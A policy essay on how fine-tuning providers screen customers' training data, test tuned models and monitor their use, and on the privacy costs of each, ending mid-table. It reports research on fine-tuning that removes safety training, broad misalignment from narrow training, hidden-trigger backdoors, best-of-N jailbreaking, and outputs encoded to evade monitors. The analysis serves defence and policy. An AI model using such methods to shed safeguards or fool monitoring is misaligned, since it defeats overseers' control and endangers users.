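# Screening customers' fine-tuning data: monitoring, disclosure and privacy

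## How hosted fine-tuning works and where customer data can be checked

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples. It adapts a general model to one task or style by changing its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Several AI companies sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer (the organisation or person that wants the adapted model) uploads a file of examples. The provider (the company that runs the service, whether or not it made the original model) trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer access to the result. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a 2024 policy brief for Stanford University by Henderson, Qi and colleagues, listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced it. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve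 platform and is due to accept the last new jobs in January 2027, but Microsoft was still offering fine-tuning in May 2026, including for OpenAI's models.

Checking customers' files can help a provider avoid hosting a dangerous model, but checking all of them means reading material that customers may have promised to keep confidential.

### What training does to a model

A training file is a list of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants, and often begins with a standing instruction. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* illustrates the format with a sarcastic chatbot. One line of the file contains an instruction to be factual but sarcastic, a question about the biggest ocean, and an answer that names the Pacific and adds a joke. After training on enough such lines, the model is also sarcastic when it answers questions that aren't in the file.

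Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a minimisation:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here *s* is the standing instruction in example *i*, *u* the prompt, *a* the wanted answer, *m* the number of examples and θ the original weights. The model assigns probability *p* to the wanted answer, and the negative logarithm of *p* is large when *p* is small. Training therefore searches for the change in weights, Δθ, that makes the customer's answers as likely as possible. The expression has no term that separates good answers from bad ones or protects what earlier training put into the weights.

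Customers could put examples in the prompt instead, but only a limited number fit. Fine-tuning can use thousands, and it also lets customers leave instructions out of the prompt. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it reported that early testers had shortened their prompts by up to 90%.

### Why providers check

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that to preserve the default model's safety features, it passed training data through its standard moderation tool and a second moderation system that used GPT-4. These features come mainly from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse requests for things like malware or bomb instructions.

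In October 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo that training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model (one whose weights people can download and run outside the provider's control). They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo responsive to nearly any harmful instruction. The GPT-3.5 Turbo jobs ran on the service whose moderation OpenAI had described that August, so the screening at the time evidently let them through.

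The tuned models also answered kinds of harmful requests that were not in the training file. Writing for policymakers, the same team (Henderson and colleagues) took this as a sign that fine-tuning had removed safeguards on what the model could already do, rather than teaching it anything new.

The researchers then wrote ten examples with no toxic content to make the model put obedience first, and these also broke the safeguards of both models. Ordinary public datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which are meant to make models more useful, weakened the safeguards too, though less. Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the effect of the harmless datasets: the model may lose earlier safety training as it learns new material, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Later models have also proved vulnerable. In *Training large language models on narrow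 tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that training on insecure code led to malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions in about 20% of cases with GPT-4o and about 50% with GPT-4.1.

Providers need to consider both customers who may want a model without safeguards and those who may get one by accident. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts a model into a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and finds out too late that the safeguards are gone. In that case, the provider's check protects the customer, who could otherwise face legal claims.

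The 2023 result also shows a limit of reading the file. A filter that looks for toxic text finds nothing in a harmless dataset, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) still gives this as the reason the damage from such data is hard to prevent. Judging a check requires both its detection rate (the share of harmful jobs it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of harmless jobs it flags), because a check that flagged every job would have a perfect detection rate but would also flag every harmless job.

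Henderson and colleagues also raised a privacy concern. They thought hosted models might eventually become easier to protect than open-weight ones, but possibly only if companies were allowed to inspect all customer data automatically.

### What the files contain

Good training data resembles the work that the model will do. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends making examples as realistic as possible and suggests historical and logged data as sources. For many customers, that means using records about real people, such as a clinic's notes or a bank's correspondence about unpaid loans. Other training files contain trade secrets. The software firm Cosine trained its coding assistant on examples of real engineers at work, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), and such a dataset may be a large part of a company's advantage over its rivals.

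The secrets in a customer's fine-tuning data often belong to other people. A law firm or clinic holds them in trust for clients or patients who agreed to confide in it, and who may never have heard of the provider.

Providers respond by promising to limit how they use customers' data. OpenAI does not train its own models on data that customers send through its API unless they opt in. Microsoft promises that training data will not reach other customers or OpenAI. These commitments are substantial, but they do not stop a provider's systems from reading the data.

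A hypothetical crisis helpline shows how these difficulties can occur together. The helpline receives more text messages than its volunteers can read promptly. It wants to fine-tune a model as a classifier that sorts messages by urgency, so that a person sees the most urgent ones first. Its training file contains 4,000 past messages, each labelled with the level of urgency an experienced counsellor gave it. Many of the senders describe self-harm or plans for suicide in their own words. The purpose is legitimate and the data is highly private, but an automated filter is likely to flag the file. The messages would also be valuable to researchers who study suicide prevention or test whether chatbots respond safely to someone in danger, because they would otherwise have to rely on invented messages.

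Ayala (2025) reported a case close to this in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on a Microsoft support forum. Microsoft's check had rejected a classifier's training data for violence, but the flagged lines were essential to the classifier. The organisation already had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission evidently did not cover training. This is one user's account, though it fits Microsoft's description of its own procedure.

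### One job from upload to deletion

The helpline starts its fine-tuning job by uploading a file of training examples. OpenAI and Microsoft both require a plain-text format with one example per line and at least ten examples, though Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands. After the upload, the provider's systems hold every message in a form they can read, because ordinary training software needs the text itself. Microsoft encrypts stored files and in most cases lets customers manage their own key. This protects the messages from outsiders, but the service still has to decrypt them to use them.

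Retention, meaning how long and for what purpose a provider keeps customer data, also starts at this stage. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning job records until the customer deletes them, though a customer can set files to expire. Neither is eligible for zero data retention, a contractual promise not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. A helpline's zero data retention contract would therefore cover eligible conversations with a model, but not the 4,000 messages in the training file.

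The data check takes place before training starts. Under Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, software checks the file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message that names the categories. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The helpline would probably get a notice citing self-harm, with an instruction to fix its data, which it cannot do. Microsoft runs the evaluation in a private workspace and says that it keeps only the final verdict, not the training data. The uploaded file remains in the customer's storage. A provider with different rules could keep more, such as the flagged lines or a mark against the customer's account.

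If the file passes, training takes anything from minutes to hours. Microsoft adjusts only a small part of the model, which is cheaper than changing all the weights. The software goes through the file several times and saves a checkpoint, a working version of the model at that point, after each full pass. OpenAI and Microsoft both make the last three checkpoints available. The provider can see progress figures, such as how accurately the model predicts the customer's answers. It also holds the new weights, which may contain traces of the data, as OpenAI cautions that a model sometimes memorises its training set instead of learning general lessons from it. A provider that deleted the helpline's file but kept the checkpoints might therefore still hold fragments of the messages. Microsoft also has a cheaper tier that copies both the data and the weights to whatever region the training runs in.

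After training, the provider tests the model's behaviour before anyone can use it. This model check and the earlier data check together make up training-time screening. OpenAI tests in 13 categories and blocks the model if too many responses fail in any of them. One category covers encouraging self-harm or giving instructions for it, and another covers statements by a speaker who intends to self-harm. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and measures how often its replies contain harmful content. Neither procedure needs the customer's file, since the provider can write the prompts, but a model that has memorised private text might repeat some of it in a reply.

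The two checks could easily give different results for the helpline. The training file is full of alarming messages and could fail the data check. The trained model might well pass its own check, because a working classifier should return only a level of urgency, which leaves little opportunity to say anything harmful. But Microsoft checks the data first and ends the job if it fails, so the model would then never be tested.

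Once the model is in use, messages from people in crisis pass through the provider's systems every day. Use monitoring is the inspection of these prompts and the model's outputs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain both, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Microsoft filters content as it passes through, and when its software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of prompts and outputs for review. Software reviews the sample first, and authorised employees step in if necessary. If Microsoft approves a customer's application, it stops storing that customer's prompts and outputs for human review, but automated review may continue. Testing can also continue after deployment. OpenAI said in 2024 that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models.

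The job ends with deletion or, where the service permits it, a download. Microsoft treats the running deployment, the underlying model and the training files as separate items to delete. It automatically removes a deployment after 15 days without use but keeps the model until the customer deletes it, so a helpline that stopped using its classifier would leave a copy behind. Customers of Microsoft's serverless service cannot download the fine-tuned model. A provider that hands over the weights can no longer see what the model receives or produces, and it cannot take the model back. Its only safeguards are the checks it ran beforehand and any terms the customer has signed.

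### Three choices

The provider has to decide when to stop monitoring. It could rely on the data check and the model check and then leave the helpline's conversations alone, or it could keep monitoring them while the model is in use. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives one reason to keep monitoring: some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and a system that evaluates each interaction separately can miss them. But a provider that links a person's messages also learns more about that person.

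Providers also have to decide how much to disclose about their rules. Microsoft's error message names a category of harm. OpenAI publishes its 13 categories and states that each has a pass threshold, but its guide does not give the thresholds. A fuller explanation would help the helpline correct its file or argue for an exception, but it would also help a customer who wanted to get a harmful file past the check.

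The last choice is who else may see the data. OpenAI lets organisations opt in to sharing fine-tuning data with it to improve its models. The helpline might prefer to give its messages to suicide researchers, or to a team building filters that distinguish cries for help from encouragement to self-harm. Its managers can sign an agreement for either purpose, but the people who sent the messages were writing to a counsellor and may not have expected anyone else to use them.

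## The case for checking only before the model is put into use

A provider could stop inspecting on the day the customer starts using the model. It would check the data and the model beforehand, record whether the model passed, and then leave the customer's prompts and outputs alone. Microsoft and OpenAI both run checks before deployment but continue monitoring afterward, so their procedures are examples of training-time screening, not evidence that either company thinks it is sufficient. Stopping there is still worth considering, because later inspection mainly affects people who have never dealt with the provider.

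### Why inspection might end at deployment

Fine-tuning adds one risk to those of an ordinary hosted model, which is that the customer's examples may change the weights for the worse. The two checks are meant to detect that change. Any customer of the ordinary model can attempt other kinds of misuse, such as asking for help with a fraud, and the provider already has rules for those. If the tuned model behaves as safely as the original, the provider has no more reason to suspect the customer who tuned it than to suspect any other customer. A provider that offers zero data retention on the ordinary model should then offer it on the tuned one too. This argument depends on the tuned model being as safe as the original, which a test can't fully establish because it only samples the model's behaviour.

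Because the check has such a narrow purpose, the provider needs to store little data. Once it has its answer, it has no further use for the flagged lines or the test transcripts and can delete them, so they can't later be stolen or leaked.

Customers also have more control over a training file than over live traffic. Before uploading its 4,000 messages, the helpline can strip out names and phone numbers, drop messages from anyone who has objected, and tell its trustees exactly what the provider will see. It can't do this with new messages, which go to the classifier as they arrive. If 200 come in each day, after three weeks use monitoring will have covered more messages than the training file holds, and after a year about 73,000. Software would do most of that reading, but that might not reassure the senders. If checking ended before the model was put into use, the helpline could truthfully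 tell them that the company running the model does not examine what they write.

Mistakes also do less harm before launch. If the provider wrongly rejects a file, a project starts late. A false alarm about a running classifier could interrupt a service that people in danger are using. A helpline's ordinary traffic, for example, would set off a self-harm filter all day, and Microsoft reserves the right to limit a customer's access when automated review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse.

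### How the data check works

Microsoft checks training data automatically as part of the job that imports the file. The check covers violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and it fails a file only if content exceeds a set severity, so mild content can pass. Customers pay nothing if their file fails.

OpenAI also rejects files before training. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces a rejection notice that lists two possible grounds: the file contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or it tries to create outputs that do. The first ground depends on quantity, so a file with a few bad examples might get through. Microsoft's published rule depends on severity instead.

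### How the model check works

Training can damage a model even when nothing in the file looks harmful, so both companies also test the trained model. Microsoft does this with a simulated conversation, using the approach it uses for its base models and covering the same four categories as the data check. If harmful replies exceed an acceptable rate, the customer cannot deploy the model and receives a message listing the categories, with advice to review the training data and resubmit the job.

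Microsoft does not charge for the training run in that case either, so it pays for training every model that fails. This gives it a reason to catch bad files at the first check. Customers also cannot avoid the safety evaluations by pausing a job. Pausing produces a working checkpoint, but Microsoft makes it available for deployment only after those evaluations.

The privacy protections in Microsoft's procedure fit the case for checking only before the model is put into use better than its other parts do. Each customer has its own workspaces for the two checks, in the same geography (a group of Microsoft's data-centre regions) as its Azure resource. This promise covers the checks but not the training, so a clinic that wants its records to stay in one region during training has to choose the more expensive Standard tier.

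The only result Microsoft keeps from this procedure is whether the model is deployable. Its detailed account of the procedure describes a preview and names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, while its current list of models that can be fine-tuned also includes GPT-4.1 and several open-weight models. The promise to store only this result has outlasted the preview: Microsoft added safety evaluations to its data terms in September 2024, and the October 2025 version still limits the log to that single assessment. Such a small record protects customers well, but it doesn't show how close a model came to failing or which prompts were used to test it.

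OpenAI's 13 categories are more specific than Microsoft's four. They separate hate from hate that includes threats, and sexual content in general from sexual content about minors. They also cover things Microsoft's categories leave out, including propaganda, sensitive data and instructions for illicit acts. OpenAI's example of an illicit request is how to shoplift, which is not violence, sex, hate or self-harm. Such gaps matter more when a provider stops checking at deployment, because it will never look for what its categories omit.

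Because each category has its own pass threshold, good results in other categories cannot offset a bad result in one. Suppose each of the 13 categories had 100 prompts and allowed five failures. OpenAI would block a model that gave eight unacceptable answers about illicit acts and none elsewhere, even though an overall average would hide the problem by showing a failure rate of only 0.6% (8 of 1,300 prompts).

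Customers can see the results by category in the job record, and OpenAI suggests using them to decide what to retrain. It also tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits their purpose. That is sensible advice for the helpline, whose worst outcome is probably a classifier that marks a suicidal message as routine. Such a model could pass all 13 categories because it produces no harmful text.

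### What Google documents

By contrast, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes no safety check of the training file or the finished model, although it covers the process from choosing a base model to deleting the tuned one. It describes an optional evaluation after training, but the customer chooses the measures, and the worked example is fluency. The training figures that Google reports, such as how accurately the model predicts the next piece of text, also concern quality. A customer could presumably add a safety measure to the evaluation, but the customer would then be designing the test for its own model. Google may well run checks that the guide does not mention, so the omission is weak evidence about its practice.

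The protection Google does describe operates while a model is in use. According to Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a fixed layer guards against output containing child sexual abuse material or copyrighted text. Customers can add filters for hate, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, and set the thresholds. Google calls these filters robust against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) because they are separate from the model. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning should not disable them, although Google does not discuss tuned models here. It warns that the filters sometimes block harmless text and miss harmful text.

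Google Cloud keeps the processed dataset and the tuned model in the region where the customer runs the job, but may move the computation to other US or EU regions without the customer noticing. In *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google Cloud promises not to train on customers' data without permission. The document's instructions for avoiding storage cover prompts, caches and sessions, but do not mention tuning files.

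Google's filters complicate the privacy argument, because a filter can block a harmful reply as the model produces it without any employee seeing the exchange. A provider could also design one that stores nothing. The helpline might accept such a filter but still object strongly to logs and human review. So a provider that wants to spare customers' users from scrutiny can keep some safeguards on at deployment, but it has to decide which ones leave a record. Google also monitors prompts for abuse, which involves logging them, though Google Cloud by default exempts customers with a master agreement from that logging.

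### When the customer takes the weights

Some services let the customer download the tuned model. After that, the provider cannot filter the outputs, see the prompts or switch the model off, so any checks must happen before release. The provider also has good reason to set stricter thresholds than it would for a model it hosts, because it cannot correct a mistake later.

This is the most private arrangement available for the customer's users. A helpline that ran its classifier on its own computers would not send new messages to any outside company.

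However, the check covers only the model as the provider hands it over. A customer could submit a harmless file, pass both checks, download the model and then strip its safeguards elsewhere, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama-2-7b-Chat. If the base model is open-weight, the customer can fine-tune it without the provider. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, both of which anyone can download. A provider that rejects a job on such a model withholds its computers and expertise from a harmful project, but the customer may find others.

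Screening before a download is therefore more useful against accidents than against determined misuse. A company that has unknowingly weakened its model's safeguards will want to find out before it puts the model on its own servers, where no provider will be monitoring it. That is a good reason to screen carefully before a download, but a much weaker reason for a provider that hosts the model to stop monitoring once the model is in use, because that provider could still act on what it learned.

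### Revisiting an old verdict

The main objection to this position is that detectors improve after a verdict has been given. In 2023, OpenAI screened training files with its standard moderation tool and with GPT-4. Such tools are soon replaced. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company withdrew its text-moderation models from its API in October 2025, recommending the newer omni-moderation, and scheduled the original GPT-4 for removal a year later. Researchers are also working on attacks that current checks can miss. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) considers an attacker whose training file looks innocent and whose model behaves well in tests, then reveals dangerous abilities in response to a trigger that only the attacker knows. A provider that acquired a detector for such files would want to run it on old jobs, but couldn't if it had kept only the verdict "deployable".

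The result of a check made before deployment can apply for years. Although OpenAI is closing its self-serve platform to new fine-tuning jobs, existing tuned models will keep running until it retires their base models. OpenAI first let customers tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023 and set October 2026 as the end date for the tuned versions, about three years later. Tuned models may last even longer at Microsoft. Microsoft's davevoutila (2026) recalls in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that the company had already promised to keep tuned models available after their base models retire.

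The objection is weaker against the model check than against the data check. A provider holds the weights of a model while hosting it, so it can retest the model whenever it has better tests. The provider writes the test questions, so it needs neither the training file nor any user's prompts. OpenAI said in 2024 that it continuously ran safety tests on fine-tuned models, which suggests that the method is practical. Someone who wants inspection to end at deployment could allow such tests and still promise that nobody reads the prompts, giving up only the fixed end date.

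Hidden triggers are harder to find by testing the model, because testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to try it. The training file would normally contain the trigger in some form, so losing the file could mean losing the best evidence of these attacks.

In practice, the training file is often still available. OpenAI could run a new detector on any file that the customer has not deleted or set to expire, without asking for the data again, though its retention rules do not mention doing this. At Microsoft, where uploads stay in the customer's own Azure resource, a new check might need only the customer's permission. But customers can delete their files as soon as their models pass, whether they have something to hide or are just careful with private data.

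The provider can meet this objection without keeping any data, by asking customers to resubmit their files when it has a better detector. The number of requests looks manageable, since in February 2026 davevoutila put the number of customers using tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in the hundreds. Computing is also unlikely to be the main expense, because a check may need to read a file only once, while training reads it several times and also adjusts the weights.

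Most of the burden would fall on the customer. To be able to resubmit its 4,000 messages on request, the helpline would have to keep them for as long as it used the classifier. If it had promised callers to delete their messages after a year, it would have to break the promise or risk losing the model. The provider would hold less private data only because the customer held it for longer, and a small charity may be worse at protecting it than a large cloud company. Resubmitting the messages would also expose them to the provider's systems a second time.

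A dishonest customer could send a different, cleaner file. The provider can guard against this by storing a fingerprint of the original, a short string that a standard cryptographic function computes from the file. The same file always produces the same string, and finding another file that matches is practically impossible. The string does not contain the text, so keeping it adds little to what the provider knows. The match has to be exact, so if the helpline had since removed one message at the sender's request, the file would no longer match. If the provider stored a separate fingerprint for each line, the other 3,999 would still match, but anyone who obtained the list could test guesses at the shorter messages one by one.

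The provider also needs a way to respond when a customer refuses to provide the file or no longer has it. If the provider hosts the model, it can set a deadline and suspend the model when the deadline passes. That would stop an attacker, but it would also punish a helpline that had deleted its messages on time. The helpline would have to collect and label a new set, pay for another round of training, and sort messages by hand until the training was finished. If the customer has downloaded the model, the provider can still ask for the file but can't suspend the model.

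## The case for monitoring the model in use as well

By monitoring a model in use, a provider can learn that an earlier check missed something without retrieving the training file. If a customer trained a hidden trigger into the model, the dangerous behaviour must appear in an output to be useful, and monitoring may catch it there. Nobody has to guess the trigger, because monitoring covers what the customer actually does with the model. The customer could still train the model to answer in a code that the monitoring software can't read.

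### Harm that appears only in use

Tests before deployment can't show what people will do with a model, and much misuse involves using ordinary abilities for harmful purposes. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models from December 2025 to August 2026. The company was less worried about AI producing new hacking tools at scale than about attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. A model that writes good network scripts could pass any reasonable safety test, because whether the scripts do harm depends on whose network they run on.

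Some misuse is also hard to recognise in any single exchange. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a person defending the company, but together they may point to an attack.

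Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is then

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

A system that judged each prompt separately and kept no trace of it would treat the 300th attempt exactly like the first.

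Monitoring can help protect customers when their credentials are stolen, and this argument should appeal to them most. A thief who obtains a customer's API key (the password that lets software use its account) can use a model that has passed every check, under the name of a customer the provider has good reason to trust. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that report, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customer's own systems, employees and customers. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. The blog describes this reason as more grounded than the talk of bioweapons, and as a standard argument for keeping logs in any security programme.

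A customer's purpose can also change after approval. Suppose the helpline runs out of money and a loan company buys it, along with its classifier. The new owner runs the classifier on social media posts to find people in despair, then targets them with advertisements. The model still rates the urgency of each message as it did before, so retesting it would reveal nothing wrong. Monitoring might detect that the inputs no longer resemble messages to a counsellor, although it couldn't reveal what the company did with the results.

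### How Microsoft monitors running models

Microsoft monitors the models it hosts, tuned or not, for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a customer is breaking the rules. Software, which may include language models, reviews suspicious samples first and doesn't store the text. Microsoft does keep text for the employees who may review it afterwards, separated by customer resource and stored in that resource's geography.

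These employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They look it up by request number on secured workstations, and a manager must first approve access each time. Reviewers for models deployed in the European Economic Area are located there.

Only customers that Microsoft classes as managed, generally larger ones with their own account team, can get the exemption from storage and human review. An approved customer can confirm that storage is off by checking that the ContentLogging setting is "false". Any automated review that continues reads prompts only as they arrive and outputs only as the model produces them. If it detects severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of restrictions on the account.

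That request makes sense, because human reviewers also clear false alarms. The exemption would keep Microsoft's employees from reading the helpline's messages, but then no one at Microsoft could look at a run of self-harm alerts and see that they came from people asking for help.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic began to require the retention of prompts and outputs for business customers who had previously had no retention. The rule doesn't cover fine-tuning files, which a separate clause of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* treats as the customer's own content. It is still the best-documented case of the trade-off facing providers of tuned models, because Anthropic, its cloud partners and its critics all argued their positions publicly.

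The change was sharpest at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. Many businesses chose Bedrock because the developers never received their data. As late as April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promised fully automated checks, no human review and no storage of prompts or outputs. The checks could cover models that customers had fine-tuned on Bedrock. According to the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, AWS revised its service terms on June 1 to let abuse detection store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days.

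On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic designated both as Covered Models, a category for models that are substantially more capable than earlier ones and pose elevated risk if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* required data to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform, and data could be kept longer for safety investigations and legal duties. A workspace with access to a Covered Model could not have zero data retention, so customers who wanted both needed separate workspaces. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already kept that data.

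The service terms let Anthropic retain and review data from Covered Models despite any other retention commitment, including zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that this requirement overrode agreements they had already negotiated. A customer could keep its zero-retention terms by staying with older Claude models.

Customers had to turn on a setting called provider_data_share to use Fable 5 on Bedrock. AWS said in its launch post that Anthropic required 30 days of retention and human review, and that once customers opted in, their data would leave AWS's "data and security boundary".

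By default, no Anthropic staff can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after automated systems flag something, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The company also promised not to train models on the data without permission. These measures protect against curiosity and commercial misuse, but they don't help a customer whose own contracts forbid any outside company to hold the text.

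### The objections

Microsoft, which was also selling access to Fable 5, was among the first to react. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), citing The Verge, reported on June 10 that the company was limiting its employees' use of the model because of the retention requirement. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Microsoft was concerned that an investigation of flagged material might expose customer data and corporate details to a rival. By default, Microsoft's employees can also read flagged text from its own cloud customers.

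InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* collected many of the wider objections from cloud customers and security researchers. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value was as neutral ground between businesses and model developers. Because Anthropic would receive prompts, a regulated company would have to amend contracts, update its list of data processors and reconsider its legal basis for each use. A German user called the rule a deal breaker. Another commenter, whose organisation handled health data, had the necessary privacy contract with AWS but not with Anthropic.

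Farris also pointed to the CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data from American companies even if they store it abroad. AWS is an American company too, so Anthropic's nationality added little to that risk. Storing the data did add to it, because Bedrock had previously kept nothing to hand over.

The launch made things worse because the retention setting became available at the same time as the models, with no advance notice to security teams. An organisation could block data sharing across all its accounts, but AWS had put the instructions in a subsection of its documentation without announcing them. Changes to the setting also went into a different log from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms could miss an employee turning it on.

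Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models because of an unrelated US government directive on export controls. It restored Fable 5 on July 1 with the retention rule still in force. Lutkus told professionals with duties of confidentiality about this in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*.

### From provider storage to customer storage

The arrangement on Amazon's cloud changed first. The July version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* stated that data retained through Bedrock stayed in AWS. But in Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called* (2026), a developer still had to select the old setting, provider_data_share, on July 5. AWS's *Data retention* now describes that mode as a legacy option that shares nothing, and directs customers to aws_review instead. AWS keeps the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days,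 its own employees do any human review, and Anthropic doesn't receive the text.

This answered Farris's objection about neutrality while keeping retention, and it probably removed much of the difficulty over health-data contracts on Bedrock. It did not help customers who objected to storage itself.

Anthropic defended the rule in its August risk report but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt the business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Competitors did not follow, and on August 19 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across related interactions. Customers keep the text on their own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customers hold. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but no content, even after a flag. The next day Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote that his company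 had been working on a similar system with more than 100 customers. The Stack quoted his reason for monitoring across requests: anomalous activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour".

Anthropic announced that system in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes three options that customers can choose separately: storage in their own cloud account, encryption keys that they manage, and fully automated review. Software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and alerts the customer, whose own staff decide what to do. Anthropic consulted every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, and many of them had said that any human reviewer had to be one of their own people. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

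Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. The current version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which added Fable 5.2 in November, limits this to a customer's own internal business applications, though some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Real-time filters still check each request, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* currently gives December 31, 2026 as the end date on Bedrock.

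The interim offer is hard to reconcile with the August claim that retention is essential. Anthropic can reasonably expect a large bank not to plan a cyberattack, so the risk from the customer itself is small. But a thief can steal a bank's key as easily as anyone else's, and Anthropic reported that looking across requests had been decisive in the case of stolen keys. To keep these customers, it has accepted less protection against stolen keys for several months. The public evidence doesn't show how much protection it has given up. Anthropic's September cases came from its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of which the 30-day rule covers, so they show that people misuse models in use but not how much more misuse the new rule would catch.

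### What storage costs the people who write the messages

The people whose words pass through the model usually can't negotiate, switch models or apply for an exemption, as customers can. At 200 messages a day, a 30-day log of the helpline's traffic would hold about 6,000 messages at any time, 50% more than the training file. The senders never agreed to the provider's terms and may not know that the provider exists.

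Any store of private text can also leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. Access controls like Microsoft's make such a mistake less likely. Automatic deletion limits a thief to roughly the last month of traffic, though a month of conversations from a crisis line is still enough to do serious harm.

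Courts can also override promises to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to build their models. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to erase. The newspaper and other publishers wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

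The order covered not only consumer chats but also the logs of API customers on standard terms, which OpenAI would normally have deleted within 30 days. A helpline on those terms would have had to tell its callers that their messages might now be kept indefinitely because of a copyright dispute they had no part in. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored no logs for them.

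In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs, effective September 26. OpenAI went back to its normal deletion schedule, but the logs it had already set aside remained available for the lawsuit. In November Wang ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order too in January 2026, and the people in those conversations had no say in either decision.

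Anthropic's 30-day limit has the same weakness, which the company acknowledges by making an exception for data that the law requires it to keep. A court could order any provider that stores data to keep it longer than promised. A provider that stores nothing avoids this risk, but a court might still order it to start logging.

### Designs between full logging and none

The systems now on offer differ mainly in what they store and who can read it.

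| Design | Example | Text kept for monitoring | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated review without storage | Microsoft, for exempt customers | None | Nobody at the provider |
| Human review of samples | Microsoft's default | Samples that show signs of abuse | Authorised Microsoft employees |
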